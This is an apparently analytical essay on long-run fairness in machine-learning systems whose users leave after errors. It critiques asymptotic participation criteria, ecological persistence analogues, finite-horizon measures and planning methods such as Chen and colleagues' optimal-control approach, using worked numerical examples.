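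For example, suppose group B has 10,000 potential members, and a model is right about all of them if it learns from at least 3,000 and wrong about all of them otherwise. An operator who starts with 4,000 participants keeps them all and gradually gains the rest. An operator who starts with 2,000 has 600 after one step, because a tenth of the 2,000 stay and a twentieth of the other 8,000 join, and the number eventually settles at about 526. Both operators use the same training method, but only the first satisfies the criterion. The second could have satisfied it by paying 1,000 more people for data before launch. An auditor who wants to judge the method itself would have to test it from several starting points.

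### Floors and achievable minimums

Ruling out collapse takes much less than full participation. An operator could instead commit to a permanent floor, a participation rate below which no group may fall once the service has had time to establish itself. With a fixed model and a floor f, the formula above gives the largest fraction of a group about whom the model can always be wrong:

e ≤ (1 − f)(1 − ε + a) / (1 − ε)

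A floor of 80% allows an error rate of about 21% if the errors always fall on the same people, but no more than 1.4% if they fall on random people at each step. A fifth of a group could therefore get useless service indefinitely without breaching the floor. Setting floors for smaller subgroups would help only if those people share an attribute that the operator records.

Setting the floor takes judgment, but it need not be arbitrary. In the example of the two operators, 3,000 is a natural choice because the service can't recover on its own from anything lower. Similarly, conservation biologists often treat a species as practically lost once its population is so small that it is unlikely to recover, even if some animals are still alive.

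Another condition is the best achievable minimum. For each available model, we take the participation rate of the group that participates least, then choose the model with the highest such rate. In the table, the minimums are 62%, 81%, 72% and 5%, so an operator would have to choose model 2. Unlike full participation, this standard is always attainable with a fixed list of models, and it ranks the models that fall short. However, nobody knows every model that an operator could have built. The standard also doesn't rule out collapse, because an operator with only model 4 available would pass by deploying it. A floor on participation is still needed to reject such a system, and the right response may be not to deploy it at all.

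### Persistence in ecology

Ecologists face a similar problem when they ask whether several species can survive together. They want a condition that rules out extinction but doesn't require any species to reach a particular size. They call it persistence, and it comes in several strengths. *Strong persistence*, as *A chemostat model with variable dilution rate due to biofilm growth* (2024) defines it, is the condition

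liminf x(t) > 0 as t → ∞

where x is the size of the population. The liminf is the lowest level that the population keeps coming close to, however long we wait. *Weak persistence* requires only that the highest such level, the limsup, be above zero. If a group's participation rate were 60% at every even step and 1/t at every odd step, it would persist weakly but not strongly.

Uniform persistence is stronger still. *On the Similarity between Epidemiologic Strains, Minimal Self-Replicable Siphons, and autocatalytic cores* (2025) defines it as requiring a single positive bound that holds from every starting state in which all the species are present. In a randomly changing environment, the bound may also have to hold however the environment changes, as in the predator-prey model of *Forward and pullback attraction under worst-case and ergodic exponents* (2026).

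Applied to groups of users, persistence rules out joint collapse but lets groups participate at different rates. However, every operator satisfies persistence in Chen and colleagues' model as written, because newcomers keep average participation from settling below 5.3% even if every prediction is wrong.

Persistence is a more useful condition if newcomers depend on current users. Chen and colleagues build this into their simulators, in which a larger user base attracts more new users, although their written rule has a constant a. Suppose the chance of joining is 0.05 × ρ. When a group is very small, its participation rate is then multiplied at each step by about

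1 + 0.05 − 0.9 × L

The group recovers from low numbers only if this factor is above 1, which requires L to be below about 5.6%. If the model is always wrong, the factor is 0.15 and the group shrinks towards zero. Collapse is therefore possible under this version of the rule, so requiring persistence limits how badly the system may treat a small group.

If the quality of service varies, the average growth rate can be misleading. *Persistence for stochastic difference equations* (Schreiber, 2011) reviews a result that whether a single species persists in a random environment depends on the average logarithm of its growth factor when it is rare. Suppose a small service's user base grows by 50% in a good month and shrinks by 40% in a bad one, and the two are equally common. The average growth factor is 1.05, but a good month and a bad month together multiply the number of users by 1.5 × 0.6,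 or 0.9. After 50 good months and 50 bad ones, 10,000 users have become about 50.

Randomness also makes a strict permanent floor too demanding. In a group of 20 people who each take part 80% of the time, independently of one another, fewer than 12 are present at about 1% of steps. Over unlimited time, nobody will be present at some steps, so no floor above zero can hold forever, even though the group is doing well. Schreiber therefore uses definitions based on probability. A population is persistent in probability if, for any small probability we choose, there is some level above zero that the population falls below with at most that probability in the long run. For groups of users, a comparable standard would be participation of at least 60% at 98% of steps, which the group of 20 meets.

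A population that gets no newcomers from outside cannot meet even this requirement. In *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (Schreiber, 2015), populations with a bounded number of individuals and no immigration always die out in finite time, because there is always some chance that everyone dies without being replaced. Extinction can take an extremely long time. In one of the paper's models, a population with an expected size of 5 at the next step has a 0.7% chance of dying out at that step. With an expected size of 50, the chance is about 2 in 10²². In such a model, a service that gains users only through recommendations is also certain to disappear eventually, so the useful questions are how soon it does and how many people it serves until then.

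Ecologists have criticized their own criteria for ignoring this. *Stationary distributions of persistent ecological systems* (2020) warns that a species can meet the conditions for coexistence and still spend long periods at very low numbers, where chance may wipe it out. According to *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment* (2019), the time to extinction can grow so slowly with population size that a species classed as persistent soon disappears in any realistic system. For instance, if the time is proportional to population size raised to the power 0.01, a population 100 times as large lasts only about 5% longer.

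Conservation biologists often estimate the probability that a species will die out, or fall below some critical size, within a given number of years. An operator could likewise estimate the chance that any group will drop below 1,000 users in the next five years. A joint collapse would raise that chance for every group.

### Harm before the limit

A criterion that covers only the limit does not constrain participation at any finite step. Suppose group B has 10,000 potential members and starts with 4,000 participants. One operator makes no errors from the start. Another is wrong about everyone for 100 steps and then makes no errors. Participation tends to 1 in both cases, so both operators satisfy asymptotically fair participation, and the second would still satisfy it if its errors lasted 100,000 steps. If we count one absence per missing person per step, the first operator causes about 120,000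 absences in total and the second about 1.13 million.

Chen and colleagues concede that relying only on their criterion can overlook disparities in intermediate phases, which some users experience even if the long-term projections seem fair. Their model also overstates the eventual recovery, because its population never changes and everyone has unlimited time to return. Real people who give up on a service may die, or no longer need it, before it improves.

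No finite record can prove or refute a claim about a limit. A service with 99% participation after 1,000 steps may collapse later, and one with 5% may recover. In one simulation by Shashidhar and colleagues, half of the potential users belong to each class, and both classes start with a 50% chance of coming to the service. At first the system moves towards full retention of both. When the majority's chance has risen to about 60% and the niche class's to 50.6%, the trend reverses, and the niche class eventually leaves altogether while the majority stays. An auditor who stopped at the turning point would have seen only improvement in both groups. The learned model changes as the mix of users changes, and this lowers the imbalance that the system can tolerate from 53.2% to about 49%. The majority's 50% share of potential users is below the first figure but above the second.

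A permanent floor on participation is easier to test. A single time step below the floor shows that the operator has broken it, although no record can show that the floor will always hold. Only a condition with a deadline, such as at least 60% participation in every group throughout the first three years, can be both proved and refuted.

### Parity on average

Long-run averages can hide harm in the same way. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies a selective program, such as a college, that makes the people it admits more successful. Two groups of equal size contain "high" and "low" types. The college admits high types first and treats the groups identically. People it admits become or remain high types with a certain probability, high types it rejects are much less likely to stay high, and low types it rejects stay low. The next generation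 starts with the resulting mix of types.

In expectation, the groups always converge to the same proportion of high types. For example, if the college has places for 30% of the population and succeeds with 90% of its students, that proportion is 27%. But chance keeps opening gaps between the groups, especially if they are small. With places for 10% of the population and about 10 people in each group, the largest gap in 100 generations averaged close to the maximum possible, with nearly all the high types in one group. With about 100 people in each group, it still averaged around half the maximum.

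These gaps close, but they can take many generations to do so. With places for 30% and a success rate of 90%, the paper's equations imply that the expected gap shrinks by about 14% per generation once the groups are near their balance point, so it takes nearly five generations to halve. If the college succeeds with 99% of its students, halving takes about 48 generations. A higher success rate therefore makes an accidental lead last longer. People born into the trailing group may live their whole lives under a disparity even though the long-run average disparity is zero.

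A small change to the model makes the gap permanent. Pokharel and colleagues give rejected members of the leading group a slightly better chance of success, reasoning that they benefit from the connections of their more successful peers. The groups start out identical and chance decides which one takes the lead, but that group then stays ahead. If the college has places for 30%, 90% of those admitted succeed, and rejected people would otherwise never succeed, an advantage of 15 percentage points is enough to leave the trailing group with no high types. With a smaller advantage, the trailing group survives but stays behind. In the early generations, a permanent gap can look the same as a temporary one.

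The study concerns success, not participation, and the fixed number of places keeps the total from collapsing. It shows that asymptotic criteria should specify whether they apply to the average or to what actually happens. Chen and colleagues' strict definition requires participation to tend to 1 almost surely, so a system that reaches full participation only on average over time, with repeated departures, does not qualify.

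### Judging a finite record

Several papers define fairness over a limited period instead. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, begin with 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses to country A in each of the first two months and 20,000 to country B in each of the next two. The other sends both countries 10,000 a month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first plan, B gets nothing for two months while people may be falling ill. They define four notions of fairness, which differ in when the assessment takes place:

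- Long-term fairness applies only at the end. The gap in total doses is then zero under both plans.
- Periodic fairness applies at regular intervals. Every two months, the gaps under the first plan are 40,000 and zero.
- Anytime fairness applies at every step. The monthly gaps under the first plan are 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and zero.
- Bounded fairness applies at points that depend on events, for example after the delivery of every million doses.

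The assessor must also decide how to combine the results from different times. Alamdari and colleagues mention the average, a sum that gives later steps less weight, and the value at the worst moment. The assessor must also decide whether a good period can make up for a bad one. Such compensation seems reasonable for countries receiving vaccines, but less so for groups of users, because the people who benefit later may not be the ones the system drove away.

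Whichever of these the assessor chooses, whether a joint collapse shows depends on what is measured at each point. In the earlier example, two groups with 10,000 potential members each start with 6,000 and 4,000 users and lose 20% per step. The lowest participation rate of any group falls from 40% to 0.5% in 20 steps, but if the assessor records the gap between the groups, anytime fairness shows an improvement at every step. Some of Alamdari and colleagues' own measures are relative. They define a process as unfair to someone who is doing worse than the average, so if everyone does equally badly, it is unfair to nobody. In their lending experiment, the score depends on the difference between the numbers of loans that two groups have received, so one loan each scores as well as a hundred each.

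An operator can also look for problems before deployment. The tool described in *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly simulates a system and its surroundings under many combinations of design choices and assumptions about people's behavior, then estimates which of these matter most. Its two main measures are the average and largest increases in unfairness relative to the start of a run. Developers can add others, such as how quickly the system becomes unfair (bias promptness) or how often it breaks a fairness requirement (violation frequency).

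She and her colleagues tried the tool on three cases. In a model of predictive policing, a measure of how unevenly the system sent police to different districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average over the simulation. The most important factor was how often police discovered crimes outside the predicted hotspots. In a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, the average gap between men's and women's scores rose from 0.25% to 2.9%, and the choice of machine learning model explained almost all the variation in how far the gap grew. If the simulations' assumptions about behavior are roughly right, a small initial gap is weak evidence of fairness later.

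The third case, lending, shows a problem with measuring increases. The gap in approval rates grew less under a lender that maximizes profit than under one that follows equal opportunity, and the choice between the two explained 77% of the variation in how much the gap grew. But the profit-maximizing lender's decisions were not necessarily fairer, because a lender whose gap stays at 30 points has an increase of zero, while one whose gap grows from zero to 5 points scores worse.

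All three case studies measure gaps between groups, so a joint collapse would score very well. In the example with 6,000 and 4,000 users, the participation gap starts at 20 points and only falls. The largest increase is zero, and the average increase over 20 steps is about minus 15 points. But FairSense accepts other measures of unfairness, so a developer could measure how far the worst-off group falls short of full participation. This shortfall starts at 60 points and reaches 99.5, an increase of 39.5. With a participation floor of 30%, bias promptness would show a breach at step 2, and violation frequency would show one at 19 of the 21 recorded steps.

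Chen and colleagues propose to deal with harm before the limit by adding a running loss, a penalty that accumulates at every step, to their objective. They leave its form open. One possibility is to add up each group's shortfall from full participation:

penalty = sum over steps and groups of (1 − ρ)

The operator who was wrong about everyone for 100 steps would get a penalty of about 113 for group B, compared with 12 for the one who made no errors. The penalty can also replace the all-or-nothing result of the limit with a number that ranks systems over any period. The operator still has to choose whose absence matters and when. If the operator discounts the future by 5% per step, an absence at step 50 counts for only 8% as much as one at the start. Simple addition also lets a gain for one group cancel a loss for another. The operator could prevent this by penalizing only the largest shortfall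 at each step.

The most important choice is again whether to measure levels or gaps. Over the 21 recorded steps of the joint collapse, the two groups' shortfalls from full participation add up to about 37, compared with 21 if participation had stayed at 60% and 40%. If the running loss added up the gap between the groups instead, the total would be about 1 for the collapse and 4.2 for steady participation, so an operator who minimized it would prefer the collapse.

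## Planning for participation: the optimal control method and its results

An operator may want high participation in every group over many steps. The simplest approach is to deploy, at each step, the model that gives the best result at the next one, but this can fail when current users influence how many people join later.

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 potential users and start with 6,000 and 4,000 users, respectively. Users recommend the service to others in their group, so each group's headcount grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on the model. Model 1 multiplies A's headcount by 1.5, up to the limit of 10,000, and B's by 0.8. Model 2 leaves A's headcount unchanged and multiplies B's by 1.5. The operator wants as many users as possible after two steps.

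| Models deployed | After step 1: A, B | After step 2: A, B | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 9,000, 3,200 | 10,000, 2,560 | 12,560 |
| 1, then 2 | 9,000, 3,200 | 9,000, 4,800 | 13,800 |
| 2, then 1 | 6,000, 6,000 | 9,000, 4,800 | 13,800 |
| 2, then 2 | 6,000, 6,000 | 6,000, 9,000 | 15,000 |

After one step, model 1 yields 12,200 users and model 2 yields 12,000, so an operator that looks one step ahead deploys model 1. The operator then switches to model 2 and finishes with 13,800 users. An operator that compares whole sequences deploys model 2 twice and finishes with 15,000. This raises the lower of the two participation rates from 48% to 60%, although A has 3,000 fewer users.

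Looking one step ahead is sometimes enough. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, study platforms that match viewers with content providers, where more viewers attract more providers and vice versa. They compare always making the best immediate match with policies that mix in some random matching. Making the best immediate match works best if the benefits of growth are linear and the same for every provider group, but it can fail if some groups improve more than others as they grow.

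Planning ahead doesn't necessarily help every group, either. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) considers a recommender serving a user of unknown type. In one example with two types, a policy that maximizes immediate reward keeps recommending an item that both types like equally, so the user's responses never reveal their type.

Suppose the two types are equally common and users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. Each user likes item 2 with probability 0.6. Type 1 users like item 1 with probability 0.95, and type 2 users with probability 0.05. Item 1 has the lower immediate reward (0.5 on average), but recommending it every time produces about 9.5 liked recommendations per user, compared with 1.5 for item 2. Almost all of those liked recommendations go to type 1 users, because 95% of type 2 users leave after the first recommendation.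 A planner that maximizes the total would still recommend item 1, so the outcome for type 2 users depends on the planner's goal as well as how far ahead it plans.

### A simplified model of who stays

Chen and colleagues use planning to pursue asymptotically fair participation, their requirement that every group's participation rate tend to 1. A plan needs a forecast of how people will respond, and forecasting each potential user separately would be too complicated. They therefore reduce each group to its participation rate:

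ρ(t+1) = r × ρ(t) + j × (1 − ρ(t))

Here r is the retention rate and j is the joining rate, the fraction of absent people who join at each step. Both fall as the group's loss rises. If the participation rate is 40%, r is 0.9 and j is 0.1, the participation rate at the next step is 42%. The method uses simulated data to estimate how r and j depend on loss.

This simplification creates a problem because the loss depends on which members are present, and a participation rate doesn't identify them. Chen and colleagues substitute DRO's worst-case calculation for the actual loss. For each group, they apply it to the whole group's data with a radius of (1/ρ − 1)², which is Hashimoto and colleagues' formula with the participation rate ρ in place of the group's share.

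If a model is wrong about a fraction e of the group, and each decision is simply right or wrong, the worst-case error rate is

e + (1/ρ − 1) × √(e(1 − e))

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.1, the forecast assumes an error rate of 10% at full participation, 30% when 60% of the group takes part, and 55% when 40% does. Raising a small group's participation therefore lowers its assumed loss, which improves its forecast retention at later steps. This gives the plan a reason to help small groups early.

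The stand-in is very pessimistic. The simulation begins with a random sample of each group, so the true error rate among participants would start at about 10% in all three cases. It should then fall, because people tend to leave after errors. Chen and colleagues prove that this forecast of participation is never higher than one based on the whole group's average loss, so it is conservative.

Chen, Li and Zhang made the opposite assumption in an earlier version, *Fairness In a Non-Stationary Environment From an Optimal Control Perspective*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. They applied the formula to rewards instead of losses, which treats the people present as the best served. In the example with 40% participation, the error rate would then be zero instead of 55%.

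In the earlier version, the data come from a small panel of people whose features the operator can always observe, whether or not they are taking part. A real operator would have to recruit such a panel, including people who had given up on the service.

### Working backwards from the final step

Chen and colleagues can't simulate infinite time, so they replace the limit with a terminal goal of choosing the whole sequence of models that gives the highest participation at some final step T. They suggest measuring participation by the sum of the groups' rates or by −log(ρ), the scale from the previous section. The sum is the same for rates of 100% and 30% as for two rates of 65%. The average of −log(ρ), where lower is better, is 0.60 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, so it favours the more even outcome. Both options measure the level of participation, so a joint collapse would score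 badly on either.

To justify the change of goal, they prove that full participation is stable under a certain condition, so a system that reaches it stays there. The proof assumes that retention and joining rates are both 100% at full participation, which is unrealistic for a model that still makes mistakes.

They search for the best sequence with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The principle gives conditions that any optimal sequence must meet. The algorithm repeats three operations:

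1. Forward pass: starting from a guess at the models, forecast each group's participation rate up to step T.
2. Backward pass: working back from step T, calculate how much a small increase in each group's rate at each step would improve the final score. These amounts become the groups' weights.
3. Update: change the model at each step to raise the weighted sum of the groups' rates at the next step.

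In the two-step example, suppose the initial guess is model 1 followed by model 2. The forward pass gives 9,000 users in A and 3,200 in B after one step, and 9,000 and 4,800 after two. In the backward pass, an extra user in A after the first step adds one user at the end, and an extra user in B adds 1.5, so the weights are 1 and 1.5. At the first step, model 1 then scores 9,000 + 1.5 × 3,200 = 13,800 and model 2 scores 6,000 + 1.5 × 6,000 = 15,000, so the update switches to model 2. The operator who looked only one step ahead had given both groups a weight of 1.

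For models with adjustable parameters, the backward pass is essentially backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks. The method may stop at a sequence that no small change would improve, even if a very different sequence would be better. The operator also has to repeat the calculation for each new starting point, which takes a lot of computation with large models. Chen and colleagues derived a faster formula from a linear approximation, but it produced worse models in preliminary tests.

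Another limitation of the code in that earlier version is that it stops forecasting once any group's forecast rate falls below 10% and scores the rates as they stand. It therefore can't distinguish a group that would settle at 9% from one that would shrink to nothing, a distinction a planner needs to prevent a joint collapse.

### What the improvement theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, updating the models never lowers the total reward over infinite time, with later steps discounted. But their plan maximizes participation at step T, so an update could improve the discounted total while making the final participation rates worse.

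The theorem also assumes that the true population process is among the candidates the operator considers when fitting its forecast. A forecast with one number per group can meet this condition only approximately, because the true process depends on which individuals are present. The proof treats the process as deterministic, although people in the simulations join and leave at random. The proof also requires the operator to find the best combination of models and forecast while keeping the new models close to the old ones, and gradient methods can't guarantee finding that combination.

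Even if every assumption held, the theorem would only rule out a decline in the chosen reward. If the reward is the sum of participation rates, a change in two groups' rates from 60% and 40% to 90% and 20% counts as an improvement. Participation that starts at 5% could also stay there.

### Results on synthetic and census data

The experiments start with 60% of group A and 40% of group B taking part. Chen and colleagues call A the majority and B the minority, though in the tests on real records each group has 1,000 potential members. They use two rules for when users leave. Under the single-error rule, a wrong prediction makes a user likely to leave at once. Under the three-error rule, a user may leave only after three wrong predictions.

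They compare the planned models with six alternatives. ERM and DRO work as before. Minimax training uses group labels to minimize the average loss of the worst-served group. The other three are reinforcement learning methods, which improve a sequence of decisions by trial and error in the simulation: policy gradient (PG), trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

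The table shows final participation under the single-error rule. The synthetic data have two clusters of points, one per group. The Adult data are the US census records that Zhang and colleagues also used, here divided by sex. The paper reports B's rate and the gap between the groups, and A's rate is their sum.

| Method | Synthetic: A | Synthetic: B | Adult: A | Adult: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100% | 32.3% | 100% | 29.2% |
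| Minimax | 100% | 22.4% | 100% | 25.2% |
| DRO | 99% | 27.5% | 100% | 29.1% |
| PG | 94% | 48.1% | 100% | 28.4% |
| TRPO | 98% | 64.5% | 100% | 28.5% |
| PPO | 96% | 40.5% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Planned models | 97% | 92.0% | 100% | 31.8% |

On the synthetic data, planning nearly triples B's final participation compared with ERM and lowers A's by three percentage points. It also does much better than TRPO, the best of the other methods. Under the three-error rule, planning works less well, and B ends at 47.1%, not far above its starting rate.

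Besides planning ahead, the planned models use a forecast and data about the whole group, while ERM, DRO and minimax learn only from current participants. To separate these effects, the earlier version by Chen and colleagues adds a "greedy" operator that uses the same forecast but looks only one step ahead. On synthetic data, long-range planning clearly beat the greedy operator under the single-error rule, but the two performed about equally under the three-error rule. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they performed about equally under both rules.

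Another test shows a drawback of the terminal goal. The researchers had many new users join group B at step 50. The planned models accounted for this and made fewer concessions to B in the first 50 steps, since B would have more users later. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage of planning, but the people in B during those steps got worse service because others were going to replace them. The terminal goal does not penalize this because it counts only the final step.

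The Adult results are much weaker. Planning leaves group B with 318 participants out of 1,000, compared with 292 under ERM. B started with 400, so planning prevents about a quarter of the loss seen under ERM but doesn't reverse the decline. Group A reaches full participation under every method.

For the three-error rule, Chen and colleagues give B's final rate on Adult as 81% in their text but 39.7% in their table. The table is more likely to be right, because 39.7% matches the participation loss printed beside it. The 81% figure also appears in the 2023 version, where the groups started at 70% and 50%, so it is probably left over from that version.

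### The smallest gap and the lowest participation

The COMPAS data come from defendants whom US courts assessed with a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Chen and colleagues again divide people by sex. In one clear case under the single-error rule, both groups shrink while the gap between them narrows. The table lists the methods from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Method | A: final rate | B: final rate | Gap | Participation loss |
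|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 33.7% | 18.4% | 15.3 points | 1.391 |
| PG | 69.8% | 26.3% | 43.5 points | 0.848 |
| PPO | 69.9% | 25.7% | 44.2 points | 0.858 |
| TRPO | 75.3% | 26.4% | 48.9 points | 0.808 |
| Planned models | 79.0% | 27.4% | 51.6 points | 0.764 |
| ERM | 79.3% | 27.1% | 52.2 points | 0.770 |
| Minimax | 78.5% | 25.6% | 52.9 points | 0.803 |

The published table does not list A's rate, but we can calculate it. For DRO, B's rate is 18.4% and the gap is 15.3 points, so A's rate is either 33.7% or 3.1%. The participation loss shows that it is 33.7%, because the average of −log(0.337) and −log(0.184) is 1.39, which matches the published 1.391, while a rate of 3.1% would give about 2.58. The text defines the participation loss as a sum over groups, which would be 2.78, so the published figures must be averages. The code in the earlier version uses a standard loss function that averages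 by default.

Under DRO, A falls from 600 participants to 337 and B from 400 to 184, so nearly half of all users leave, while the gap narrows from 20 points to 15.3. Every other method leaves both groups with more participants, but none narrows the gap. An operator who chose the method with the smallest gap would choose the worst one for both A and B. The ratio of B's rate to A's would lead to the same choice, since it is 0.55 under DRO and at most 0.38 under any other method.

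Other methods share DRO's problem. The four methods with the smallest gaps also have the four highest participation losses. Much of their apparent fairness comes from lower participation in A, with no gain for B, so the levelling-down objection applies to them.

Under the three-error rule, by contrast, DRO leaves A at 100% and B at 7.5%, a gap of 92.5 points. Someone comparing gaps would choose DRO under one assumption about departures and reject it under the other. DRO ranks last on participation loss in both cases.

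Planning itself achieves almost nothing on COMPAS. It leaves B with three more participants per 1,000 than ERM and A with three fewer, so the total is the same. If people's decisions were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, even averaged over five runs. Under the three-error rule, the planned models tie with TRPO and PPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to COMPAS having a smaller disparity in representation between the sexes, but the experiment used equal samples and the same starting rates as on Adult. PG's published gap under that rule, 86.3 points, is impossible with a B rate of 31.7%, since A's rate would have to be above 100% or below zero. The participation loss implies a gap of about 64 points.

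### What simulated departures can show

These experiments show what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, which is enough to test a measure. The COMPAS result proves that a method can have the smallest gap and the lowest participation at once. But the experiments can't predict how many users a real service would keep, because all the joining and leaving is invented, as it is in Zhang and colleagues' test on census records. Real defendants can't choose to stop using COMPAS after it makes a mistake.

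The invented part has a large effect on the results. In the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues started the Adult simulation with 3,000 people per group and participation rates of 70% and 50%, and the planned models finished at 93% and 78% under the single-error rule. In the later version, with lower starting rates and other changes, these models finished at 100% and 31.8%. On synthetic data, minimax kept more of group B than ERM in the earlier version (76% against 53%) but less in the later one (22.4% against 32.3%). There seems to be no independent replication to show which results are typical.

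The simulations also favour the planner, because its forecast and the simulated users are built on the same basic assumption that better predictions keep more people. With a wrong forecast, planning can be worse than looking one step ahead. In the two-step example, suppose model 2 actually multiplies B's headcount by 1.2 instead of 1.5. An operator who follows the original plan and deploys model 2 twice ends with 11,760 users. Deploying model 1 and then model 2, as the one-step operator did, gives 12,840.

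Better evidence is hard to get. Palit and colleagues note that ordinary credit datasets record decisions under a single lending rule and don't follow people through repeated applications, so they can't show how applicants would respond to a different rule. Measuring long-term harm in a live experiment would mean deploying rules that the lender expects to fail, which Palit and colleagues consider unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. Even a company with its own records would struggle to estimate the effect of each decision. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that data on whether users return are sparse, arrive late and only partly reflect any one recommendation, so it looks for earlier behaviour that predicts whether they will.

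### Later methods that plan for retention

Several newer methods also take participation into account, including a constrained gradient method by Raab and colleagues. The look-ahead method of Kiyohara and colleagues estimates how many viewers and providers a policy would eventually attract, then chooses the policy that would serve viewers best at those numbers. They divide the loss from a bad policy into the loss from poor matches for the people present now and the loss from a smaller or less suitable population later. The one-step policy minimizes only the first.

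In a synthetic test with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of providers, the one-step policy concentrated attention on a few providers and lost many of the others. Viewers eventually did worse than under random matching, and the look-ahead policy did best. A second test used viewing records from KuaiRec, a video dataset, though the population changes were still simulated. In this test, the one-step policy beat random matching, and the look-ahead policy only equalled the one-step policy in total viewer satisfaction. A blend of the two with 60% weight on looking ahead did best. Planning in the synthetic test used the exact rules for how people would respond, while planning in the KuaiRec test used estimates from data, so the smaller advantage in the second test may be closer to what a real platform could expect.

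Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator in which people gradually stop applying if the lender keeps refusing their group. Learning methods that took this response into account did better on every measure than standard reinforcement learning, which ended up approving almost everyone who applied. The choice of goal still made a large difference. When the lender had to meet equal opportunity, it did so early on and then behaved as if profit were its only goal. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender instead had to close the gap in wealth between the groups, nearly everyone received a loan, and the lender kept about two thirds of its maximum profit.

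This result is only limited evidence for planning with relative measures such as the wealth gap, because nobody's wealth can fall in this simulator. A repaid loan raises the borrower's wealth, and a default or refusal leaves it unchanged, so the two groups cannot become poorer together. Participation can fall in both groups at once, and an operator who planned to minimize its gap could end up with a result like DRO's on COMPAS.

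Operators have been slow to adopt this kind of planning. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, few companies use reinforcement learning for recommendations in production. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that existing methods for learning fair long-term policies require either knowing how decisions change the population or being free to make some decisions at random. A lender that makes random decisions can refuse people who would have repaid, and they may not apply again.

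## Other long-run criteria, and whether they register a joint collapse

Asymptotically fair participation is one of several long-run fairness criteria. Others require equal participation rates, equal qualifications, equal wealth or similar average scores after a process has run for a long time. Most of them limit the gap between groups, so a process could satisfy them even if every group ended up equally badly off. Ruling out a joint decline then requires something else, such as an assumption about how people behave or a separate goal for the operator.

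### Equal participation rates

Raab and colleagues want an operator to serve people well while keeping participation similar across groups. The operator chooses each group's loss, L, so as to

minimize the sum over groups of L × ρ, subject to variance of ρ ≤ v

Here ρ is the group's participation rate, which falls as L rises, and v is the limit the operator sets on the variance of these rates across groups. With two groups, the variance is the square of half the gap between their rates, so a v of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points.

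If nobody in any group takes part, the variance is zero and the constraint holds. An empty service would even be the operator's best outcome if L were an ordinary error rate. Suppose two groups have the same loss, and ρ = 1 − L in each.

| Loss in each group | Participation in each group | Sum of L × ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
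| 100% | 0% | 0 |

An operator that can't reduce its error rate below 10% would get a better score by making every decision wrong, because everyone would leave and there would be no further loss to count.

Raab and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming that losses are never positive and that a loss of zero means zero participation. A loss is then a negated benefit. In their experiments the benefit is accuracy, so 90% accuracy is a loss of −0.9. If participation equals accuracy, the sum for two groups is −1.62 at 90% accuracy and 0 when nobody takes part. The operator minimizes this sum, so an empty service is now its worst outcome.

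They explain that the assumption limits the problem to operators with a reason to want high participation, not those that gain by eliminating costly users. The operator's interest in having users therefore prevents a joint collapse, and the fairness constraint contributes nothing. Some operators, such as a public office that pays out benefits, bear a net cost for each person they serve. For them, positive losses are the realistic case, and they could satisfy the constraint by driving everyone away.

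The operator must also predict how participation will respond to a new model. In the paper's main illustration, the squares of the two groups' benefits can sum to at most 1, and half of a group takes part when its benefit is 0.62. The table applies those rules to an operator that treats participation as fixed and picks the model that looks best under that assumption.

| | A: benefit | B: benefit | A: participation | B: participation | Total benefit |
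|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.75 | 0.66 | 93% | 70% | 1.158 |
| What the operator expects | 0.80 | 0.60 | 93% | 70% | 1.162 |
| What happens | 0.80 | 0.60 | 97% | 40% | 1.017 |

The operator expects a tiny improvement but loses 12% of the total benefit, and the gap between the groups more than doubles.

Raab and colleagues' method avoids this by measuring the response. The operator gives slightly different versions of the model to random users and estimates how small changes affect both the total loss and the variance, including the effect of people joining or leaving. The method then takes a small step that lowers the total loss. If the variance is above the limit, the step must also remove at least a fixed fraction of the excess, to a first approximation. With a limit of 0.01, a variance of 0.03 and a fraction of one fifth, the step must lower the variance by at least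 0.004.

They prove that, with small enough steps and exact measurements, the process converges to a local optimum that respects the limit. A local optimum is a model that no small change would improve. Under their assumptions, an empty service isn't a local optimum, but the method would give little help to an operator that has nearly lost all its users. With the participation curve above, improving a group's benefit from 0.1 lowers the total loss about 40,000 times more slowly than improving it from 0.62, because hardly anyone responds.

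Raab and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One ignores the model's effect on participation, and the other accounts for it when lowering the total loss but not when limiting the variance. Two tests used census records from Alabama to predict people's incomes, with groups defined by income. The third used film ratings to predict whether someone prefers mystery films to adventure films, and aimed for equal participation by men and women. The new method reached a local optimum within the limit every time, which the others rarely did. In the census test with three groups, it increased the disparity at first, which Raab and colleagues attribute to a large initial step. They also warn that violations may remain large for many steps before the method converges.

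These tests show that the method can work, but not how often it would. The researchers invented the participation curves and chose them, along with the starting points, to produce a variety of outcomes. The census test with two groups also has an unusually sharp conflict, because each group consists of the people for whom one of the model's two possible answers is correct. A model that gave everyone the same answer would be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

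### Equal qualifications

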